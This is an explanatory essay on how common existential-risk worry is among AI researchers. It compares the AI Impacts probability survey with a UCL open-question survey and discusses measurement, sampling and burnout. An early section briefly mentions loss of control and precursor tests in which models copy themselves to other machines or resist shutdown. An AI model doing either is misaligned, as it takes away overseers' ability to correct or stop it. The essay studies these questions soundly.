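# Existential-risk worry among AI researchers: how common it is and how it relates to their work and wellbeing

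## What counts as worry, and whose worry is measured

Some AI researchers think AI could lead to human extinction or a similarly bad and permanent outcome. Surveys of how common this worry is have produced results that look very different. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked people who had recently published in leading AI venues how likely such an outcome was, and the typical answer was 5%. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a broadly similar population what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk.

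Each side of the public argument cites a different survey. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with an earlier round of the probability survey and concludes that concern about disaster is widespread in the field. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, a member of the team behind the 3% figure, replies that "our survey suggests not". The two results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and still be more concerned about something else.

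In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. That includes futures with survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In work on AI, the term usually means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Estimates can differ a lot depending on whether they include the second outcome, so anyone quoting one has to say which outcomes it covers. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period.

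Loss of control is one route to such an outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It might involve one system or many, and might happen by accident or because somebody deliberately released a system built to act on its own. The evidence so far comes from tests for precursors, such as models copying themselves to other machines or resisting shutdown.

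The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which AI helps people do the harm. Biological weapons are the usual example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Most misuse is far less severe, such as the scams and blackmail the report also covers, so a researcher who answers "misuse" in a survey may mean anything from spam to a man-made pandemic.

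### Estimate, concern, fear and strain

"Worry" can mean at least four different things. A risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is the probability a person gives for an existential catastrophe. A top concern is what a person names when asked what worries them most about AI. Felt fear is anxiety or dread about the outcome. Strain is lasting difficulty resting, switching off or staying motivated, short of a diagnosable disorder.

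Marta, a hypothetical researcher, works on medical imaging at a university. She thinks machines will probably outdo people at everything within her lifetime, and she hasn't heard a convincing plan for controlling them. When pressed for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, she says 20%. But when asked what worries her most, she says hospitals are buying diagnostic software that fails on patients unlike the ones in its training data. She has seen this happen and can do something about it. She sleeps well, likes her job, and thinks about extinction about once a year, usually when she receives a survey.

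In a survey of probabilities, Marta's answer would be four times the typical one. In a survey of top concerns, hers would be the reliability of AI, and her answers to a wellbeing questionnaire would show no problems. All three results would be correct, but it would be a mistake to read one as if it were another.

Karanam writes that the team asked researchers "what keeps them up at night", which describes felt fear, but the question itself asked for the one thing that most worried them. People can name a biggest worry without losing sleep over it, or lie awake over their second biggest, which they could not report because the question allowed only one answer.

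We also can't safely infer fear from a probability estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* says in a footnote that many people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards", and that even 5% ought to cause extreme alarm. The comment about trading figures is only an impression, and it comes from campaigners, but if it is right, plenty of people hold high estimates and feel very little. The same collection quotes two researchers who gave similar estimates in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20% and described asking people to talk him out of it, "because I'll be so much happier". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, asked for the chance that she would herself die from AI before 2100, also said about 20%, "off the top of my head". Although they were answering different questions, Bengio's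 answer shows that his estimate distressed him, while we can't tell from Krakovna's number how she felt.

### Reading the numbers

Surveys that collect probabilities usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, but the mean is 15.6% because one person's answer is so high. If that person had answered 99% instead, the mean would be 23.4% and the median would still be 5%.

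Real answers are similarly lopsided. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median better describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects the minority who think catastrophe quite likely. A median of 5% means only that at least half of respondents said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less, so they could still disagree enormously.

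The response rate is the share of invited people who answered, but survey teams differ in what they count as a response. The probability survey had a rate of 15%, with 2,778 responses out of 18,459 working email addresses. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

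A low response rate is a warning of possible nonresponse bias, not proof of it. This is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, and it seriously distorts a result only when the missing group is both large and different in its opinions. The *FAQ* on the probability survey run by the research group AI Impacts gives a small example. Women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and those who did answer expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than men did. This biased the results, but it can't have shifted the totals far, because women were only about one in ten of the population surveyed.

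### Whose answers they are

The people in these studies fall into four rough groups. One is published AI researchers, who are invited because they have written AI papers. Most work in universities. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents were at universities or research organisations. This group includes both theorists and scientists from other fields who apply AI tools to their own problems.

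Staff at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, see new systems before outsiders do, and many have money and careers that depend on those systems. Outsiders have no obvious way to draw a fair sample of these staff. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies take over more of the research, commercial secrecy could make it harder to hear from researchers.

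Safety specialists are people whose job is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, inside or outside AI companies. People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to apply for these jobs, so safety specialists are partly selected for worry.

Forecasting panels consist of people recruited to make predictions, some for their track record and some because they volunteered. Many of these forecasters have never built an AI system.

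These groups give very different answers, even to an identical question. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) summarises a study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The last figure is uncertain because there were only 15 of those specialists, but even the bottom of its uncertainty range (1.9% to 14%) is well above the top of the superforecasters' range, 0.75%.

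The label "forecasters" can also mislead, since it covers the calmest people in one study and some of the more alarmed in another. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Of the published researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023, 38% gave 10% or more. Epoch AI likens its forecasters to junior AI professionals, with views fairly common in the AI safety community. Part of the gap between the two sets of forecasters comes from the questions, since the superforecasters had a deadline of 2100 and did not have to assume that such machines would exist, but a good part probably comes from how they were recruited.

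*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard, using almost the same question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers. Before the event began, the audience's median fell in the 40–60% bracket. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to a small change in wording, the use of brackets instead of free answers, and two years of rapid AI progress between the surveys. It would clearly be wrong to report that audience's answers as the views of AI researchers. Applying a figure from safety specialists to company engineers, or from professors to either group, is the same error on a smaller scale.

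It is less clear why the groups differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues noticed that participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may seek them out. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

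### Burnout, and what a job takes and gives

Worry about extinction should also be distinguished from burnout. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that "has not been successfully managed". Its three parts are exhaustion, growing distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The organisation does not classify burnout as a medical condition, and it applies the term only to work, so even severe dread about the future is not burnout. An engineer at an AI company can burn out from bad management and long hours without ever having thought about extinction.

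Occupational psychologists often explain burnout with the job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues set out in 2001. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort and so cause strain, such as heavy workloads, time pressure or distressing material. Resources are the parts that help people get the work done, reduce the strain or help them grow. They include control over one's own work, support from colleagues and a sense that the work means something.

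In the model, demands and resources affect people through separate processes. Heavy demands wear people down until they are exhausted, while a lack of resources reduces their motivation and leads them to detach from the job. Resources also reduce the harm that demands do, so the same long hours affect someone less if they set their own priorities and have supportive colleagues.

Existential stakes can be both a demand and a resource at work. They are a demand because they remove the natural stopping point from a working day. If the outcome matters to everyone alive, no amount of effort is obviously enough, and an evening off can feel like neglecting a duty. They are a resource because they give the work a sense of meaning that few jobs can match. One person can get both effects from the same belief, possibly in the same week.

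Suppose Marta leaves medical imaging for a safety team, and her risk estimate is still 20%. If the team can delay a product launch when its tests find a problem, the stakes may well keep her motivated. If managers thank her for her findings and launch anyway, the stakes are the same but she has no control over them, and based on the model we would expect trouble. Her risk estimate is the same in both cases, so we could not use it to predict in which one she would burn out.

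This flexibility is also a weakness, because a defender of the model could explain any result after the fact, whether high risk estimates went with more burnout, less burnout or no difference. A real test would have to measure control and support in the same people who give the risk estimates, preferably more than once, since exhaustion might itself make people more pessimistic about the future.

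## The AI Impacts survey of published AI researchers

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its latest published results are from October 2023. For that survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 92% of these people and emailed that 92%.

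The team's emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people who cared a lot about extinction, or were tired of hearing about it, had no obvious reason to accept or refuse on that basis unless they recognised the group or followed the links to its earlier surveys.

The team also tested payment in a pilot, offering 5% of the addresses $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. After at least four reminders, the response rate reached 15%, which is fairly normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the typical response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%.

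To keep the questionnaire to around 16 minutes, the team gave most questions to only some respondents, chosen at random, so each smaller group is still a fair sample of everyone who took part. This design has caused confusion about the response rate. In Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a critic of the 2022 round puts the rate at 4%, but it was 17%. The lower figure probably comes from counting only the 162 people who got one of the extinction questions and treating everyone else as if they had refused to answer it.

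### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Everyone in the 2023 survey got a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

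Near the end, each person also got one of three questions more directly about extinction. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The control version gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of the same outcome. The hundred-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. None of the three included the assumption that machines would outdo humans at everything.

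| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome (asked of everyone) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Depending on the question, then, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of something about as bad as extinction.

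The median answer was 5% in the general version and 10% in the control version, which makes the difference look bigger than it is. The share of people who answered 10% or more was only about four percentage points higher in the control version, at 51% compared with 47%. People tend to give round numbers, and few seem to have picked anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumped from 5% to 10% once that share passed half.

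Still, extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet people who were asked about losing control gave higher answers on average. The same thing happened in 2022. My best explanation is the usual one from research on judgment, that people find an outcome more believable when they are given a cause for it.

The question that went to everyone is odd in the opposite way. It got the lowest mean, 9%, even though respondents had to assume that machines can outdo humans at everything, which should, if anything, make catastrophe seem more likely. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and seeing the other four may have led them to give less to the worst one.

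### What a median of 5% means

The 5% figure is the median probability that researchers gave for human extinction, not the share of researchers who expect it. If 100 researchers all answered 5%, the median would be 5%, but none of them would expect extinction, since each would think survival nineteen times as likely. If five were certain of extinction and the other 95 ruled it out, 5% of researchers would expect it, but the median would be zero.

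On the question everyone got, Grace and colleagues found that one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more, so at most about one in ten thought it more likely than not. That limit would be higher for the direct extinction questions, where a larger share gave high answers.

Journalists have also made other mistakes with the figures, each of which makes researchers look less worried than they were. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean for that question was 16.2%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave 5% as the chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but participants asked about losing control gave a median of 10%. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* said 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That was the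 share among optimists, while 58% of all participants gave it at least a 5% chance.

Campaigners tend to quote a different number. According to Upcarta, Tristan Harris and Max Tegmark both told the public that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The critic calls this a factoid, but it is close to the 2022 results, in which 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and the question about human inability to control AI had a median answer of 10%. The main problem is the word "extinction", because the direct questions also covered severe and permanent disempowerment, and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total.

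The answers also varied widely. For the general version, Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range (the width of the band holding the middle half of the answers) of 19 percentage points. The bottom of that band must lie between zero and the median of 5%, so the top must lie between 19% and 24%. A quarter of respondents therefore gave answers of at least 19%, nearly four times the median. By the same reasoning, the most worried quarter gave answers of 29% or more in the control version.

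Many of the respondents who gave worrying answers were optimists. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. The typical respondent was unsure how the future would turn out, and 64% put some probability on both extremes.

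Respondents gave sizeable estimates of extinction risk but did not consider extinction the most deserving of concern. In the survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. This makes it less surprising that only 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk when they could pick just one worry.

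Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Some of these researchers presumably also gave catastrophe a real chance. They may have thought the public was worried about the wrong catastrophe, or never compared their two answers.

### Earlier rounds and a missing one

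AI Impacts has asked about the probability of extremely bad outcomes in nearly the same words since 2016, and the median answer has been 5% every time. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 researchers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives its medians as 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one. In 2022, 738 people answered, and the median for an extremely good outcome had fallen to 10%. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

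The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median is a poor guide to whether opinions have changed because so many people answer exactly 5%. It can stay there through quite large changes of opinion and then jump to 10% after a small one.

The change in who was invited probably didn't cause the fall. The team widened its pool from two venues to six between those rounds, but respondents from the two original conferences had opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

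The results of the survey's 2024 round are overdue. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked in July 2025 for data more recent than 2023, and Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later, they were still "coming soon". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a prediction market on whether the next median would rise above 5%. In March 2026, its creator extended the deadline to wait for the results. As of December 2026, AI Impacts appears not to have published the 2024 results or any from a later round.

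The survey responses behind the 5% are therefore more than three years old. The journal article came out in October 2025, so citations to it can make the data look newer. The respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, but nothing that AI companies have released since.

We can't safely guess which way their answers would have moved. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 round, and by 2047 in the 2023 round fourteen months later. Although they expected the technology sooner, their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell.

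*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, and 35% chose something slower than the current speed, while 38% chose something faster. The comparison hints at a shift in opinion, but the two questions differ. Researchers can also want a slowdown because of jobs or deepfakes rather than existential risk, so the newer result doesn't give us an updated risk estimate.

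### The case against the questions

Soon after the preprint came out in January 2024, several researchers criticised it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that someone could use almost any answer given under that assumption to support an alarming conclusion.

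Dietterich also doubted that the answers were worth much. He thought most respondents were not carrying out a careful risk analysis, and they did not have to back up their predictions. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the team asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspected that the people who do answer are more junior.

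Some researchers suspected that AI Impacts' links to effective altruism had influenced how the team framed its questions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest possible benefit, and many of its members regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and the journal article lists two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

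Dietterich's narrower complaint doesn't explain the results. Only the question that went to everyone contains the assumption about high-level machine intelligence, and it produced the lowest mean and the fewest answers of 10% or more. People gave higher answers to the direct extinction questions, which don't make that assumption. Van Erven's complaint has a similar problem, because estimates were higher when the question specified a mechanism, loss of control.

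Dietterich's broader complaint has more merit. Each direct question asks for the probability of a single terrible outcome, and someone who has never considered it must either skip the question or come up with a number. The average was lower when respondents had to weigh the worst outcome against four others. The questions differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that singling out one outcome inflates the answers. But the same people answered both kinds of question, so the gap can't come from who was in the sample.

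### How far the organisers' reply succeeds

Grace replied to the critics in October 2025 in a Q&A on the AI Impacts blog. She writes that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money it raised went to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please the funders.

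That is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but few critics seem to have made one. The subtler worry is that people who care about extinction will naturally write several questions about it and none about, say, the chance that AI stagnates. Openness is the better defence here. The team registered its plans for the 2023 analysis in advance and put the questions and anonymised data online, so sceptics can check whether the analysis was fair, though they may still doubt that these were the most important questions to ask.

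The organisers did more than most survey teams to check how respondents differed from non-respondents. They looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, so Mitchell was right that senior people were harder to reach. Researchers in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate.

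These gaps don't seem to have inflated the 5%. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in Europe or North America, so more answers from the Asian group would probably have raised the estimates. Seniority made a modest difference. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations and 48% of those with at least twenty years in their field. The median for that last group must have been slightly below 5%.

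However, this check has a weakness that the reply doesn't address. Comparing people's jobs and citations can reveal a bias in opinion only if those traits correlate with opinion, and in this survey most of them barely did. Two researchers with identical careers might give 0% and 40%. If the one who would have said 0% found the subject silly and deleted the email, the comparison would not detect the resulting bias.

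Better evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". AI Impacts looked separately at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, so the worried minority probably didn't produce the headline figure.

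Unworried people may still have been more likely to skip the survey. Some, including Dietterich, did so on principle. In the 2024 round, the team added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of them gave reasons that included objections to the effects of this sort of research, but 12 responses are too few to show how common that attitude is.

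There is less reason to worry about bias from people who opened the questionnaire and then dropped out. About 15% left without answering anything, most of them probably before the page that first mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least concerned, the median answer would still have been 5%. This argument holds for 2023 but would be harder to make for 2022, when only 73% finished.

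The reply also relies on the team having asked about extinction in several ways and received similar answers. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular phrase and that more than a handful of people answered. But all four questions mention extinction and ask for a percentage. If mentioning extinction makes people take it more seriously, or if asking for a percentage pushes them towards numbers like 5, the effect would be present in every version, so agreement between the versions can't rule it out.

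Asking for percentages may inflate estimates of the risk. Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. Grace responds that people who believe the risk is minuscule would naturally type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. She adds that nobody seems to have replicated the finding. She also points out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, with a median of 9%, even though they had probably come across more examples of rare events, which should have lowered their estimates if such examples have this effect.

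I find her first point fairly convincing about people who definitely believe the risk is tiny, but less so about people with no definite belief, who may use 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but who knows". The respondents who had barely thought about the subject are the best evidence that activists did not drive the result, but they are also the most likely to have guessed 5% on the spot. The higher figure among those who had thought more doesn't settle the matter, since they may have been worried before they gave the subject much thought.

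Other surveys suggest that a sizeable group of researchers is worried, but that the exact figure of 5% is uncertain. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers about the same five long-run outcomes, and the 524 respondents gave the extremely bad one a median probability of 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed.

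Grace and Dietterich disagree less about the value of the forecasts than their exchange suggests. Grace calls the answers rough estimates, says experts' predictions are inconsistent, and would like to see dedicated analysis of the risks. Her main argument for the survey is that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers show otherwise. She is right about that. In October 2023, many published researchers, including many with no particular interest in the subject, were unwilling to call the chance of extinction negligible when asked. AI Impacts could easily test whether they would still give 5% if they had to answer in odds, by putting the question that way to a random half of its next sample.

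## The University College London survey that asked an open question

Asking people how likely extinction is puts the idea in their heads, even if they had never thought about it. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and provided an empty box for the answer, so extinction came up only if a researcher raised it. They thought surveys that ask for forecasts, including the AI Impacts one, treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge and hid how varied and uncertain their opinions were.

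The team found its researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors in total. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

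This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed, because it could include anyone with a paper on the site, even if no leading conference had accepted their work. It includes social scientists who study AI as well as people who build it. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. They worked in 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

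Between 20 June and 22 July, 7,595 people started the survey, which gives the published response rate of 7.6%. The 5,318 who finished it were about 5.3% of those invited. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 wrote something in the box about their biggest worry.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace points out that the UCL team excluded a fifth of its completed surveys and doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. The lack of a nonresponse check is the more serious problem. The team mentions only two conditions for including a survey, completion and consent, so the 1,058 excluded respondents presumably finished without ticking "yes" on the consent form. It is hard to see why that would remove more people with one opinion about extinction than another.

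### From 3,718 answers to 51 categories

Counting free-text answers requires sorting them into categories, which social scientists call coding. The UCL team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and went back to reading the answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and applied them to the whole set, giving each answer up to three. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

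These are the most common answers, along with others that bear on existential risk:

| Category | Share of answers | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
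| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears about AI being unsafe |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No concern about AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

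The 3% figure is rounded from the 3.4% in the table, or about 126 people. Existential risk came sixteenth, behind the worry that others were exaggerating what AI can do.

The category shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into nearly 1.4 categories. An answer such as "job losses, and possibly extinction" would count towards two. The 3.4% is therefore the share of people who mentioned existential risk, and slightly fewer may have considered it their biggest worry.

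In another respect, the figure is probably too low. The team's example of a "safety" answer is "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI that can do most things at least as well as people. That respondent could easily have been thinking of extinction. The example for "disempowerment" is about humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable and act more independently. AI Impacts asked about extinction and severe, permanent disempowerment together, so its survey might have counted this worry as existential, but the University College London survey put it in a separate category.

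The shares of answers coded as existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. That is an upper limit, because some answers probably received two of these codes and others had nothing to do with catastrophe, such as one that called AGI "the most interesting one". So between 3% and 12% of respondents named existential risk or something close to it. Karanam also says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group was worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

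The two largest categories may also include some people who fear a catastrophe, since Karanam found that few of those who wrote about misuse gave specific examples. The example given for malicious use comes from someone who said they weren't worried about a rogue superintelligence, but this was one answer out of nearly 400.

The 3.4% figure also looks small because there were 51 categories. An even spread would have given each about 2.7%, so existential risk was slightly above average. The team combines malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use when it reports that nearly a quarter of respondents were worried about what people do with AI. Worries about advanced AI were split among five categories, so each category's figure is smaller than the combined figure would be.

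### Who named existential risk

Answers differed most clearly between people who expected AGI and those who didn't. About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. Existential risk or alignment was named by 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. The paper combines the two categories here, but the percentages look too low to cover both and may be for existential risk alone. Hype was named by only 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable, compared with 10% of those who didn't.

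It makes sense that people who don't expect AGI rarely worry about being wiped out by it, but it is more surprising that so few of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable did. If the 5% figure is right, about 95% of them wrote about something else. As a group, they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Karanam reports that the share of respondents who named existential risk, 3%, was about the same in universities and industry. But only 23% of the sample worked in industry or government, so at most about thirty of the people who named it worked in industry. "Industry" also includes any firm whose staff post AI papers, so a data scientist at a bank counts as much as an engineer at OpenAI. We can't learn much from this comparison about staff at the companies building the most capable models.

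Researchers in firms named hype more often than those in universities (7% compared with 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% compared with 7%), and hardly any mentioned the environment. They were also more likely to say the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% compared with 4%). The paper mentions no difference between men and women on existential risk.

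Some of these gaps could be flukes. The team treated a difference as statistically significant if it would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. It divided the sample in five ways, and checking all 51 categories for each would produce about a dozen false positives. The difference on hype between firms and universities is very unlikely to be a fluke, since chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 50,000 tries. The smaller gap on jobs, for which the team gives no such figure, is less certain.

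### How 3% fits with 5%

The median AI Impacts respondent put the probability of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%, and 3% of the UCL team's respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry. In a group of 100 researchers whose answers matched both results, at least 50 would put the probability at 5% or more, and at least 47 of those would be more worried about something else.

One of the 47 might think extinction is 5% likely, mass unemployment is 40% likely, and widespread, convincing fake videos are almost certain. If she worries most about what she expects to happen, she will write "fake videos", and both of her answers will be sincere.

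The people with high estimates are harder to explain. In the AI Impacts survey, about ten in 100 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Even if all three people in 100 who named existential risk came from this group, the other seven would have named something else despite their high estimates. Using the wider count mostly resolves this, because up to 12 people in 100 named something related to advanced AI, and they could include all ten.

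A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. Someone who worried in proportion to expected deaths would name extinction at 5%, and probably still at 0.5%. Most researchers evidently don't worry this way. They may be more troubled by harms they can already see, or they may have answered "5%" without really believing it. The UCL team did not ask for probabilities, so we can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

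AI Impacts' respondents also ranked false information well above a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals, so we can reject the idea that the two teams simply found different kinds of people. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that, anecdotally, AI researchers often express more concern about issues other than extinction. The two teams agree on this point, although each has criticised the other's methods.

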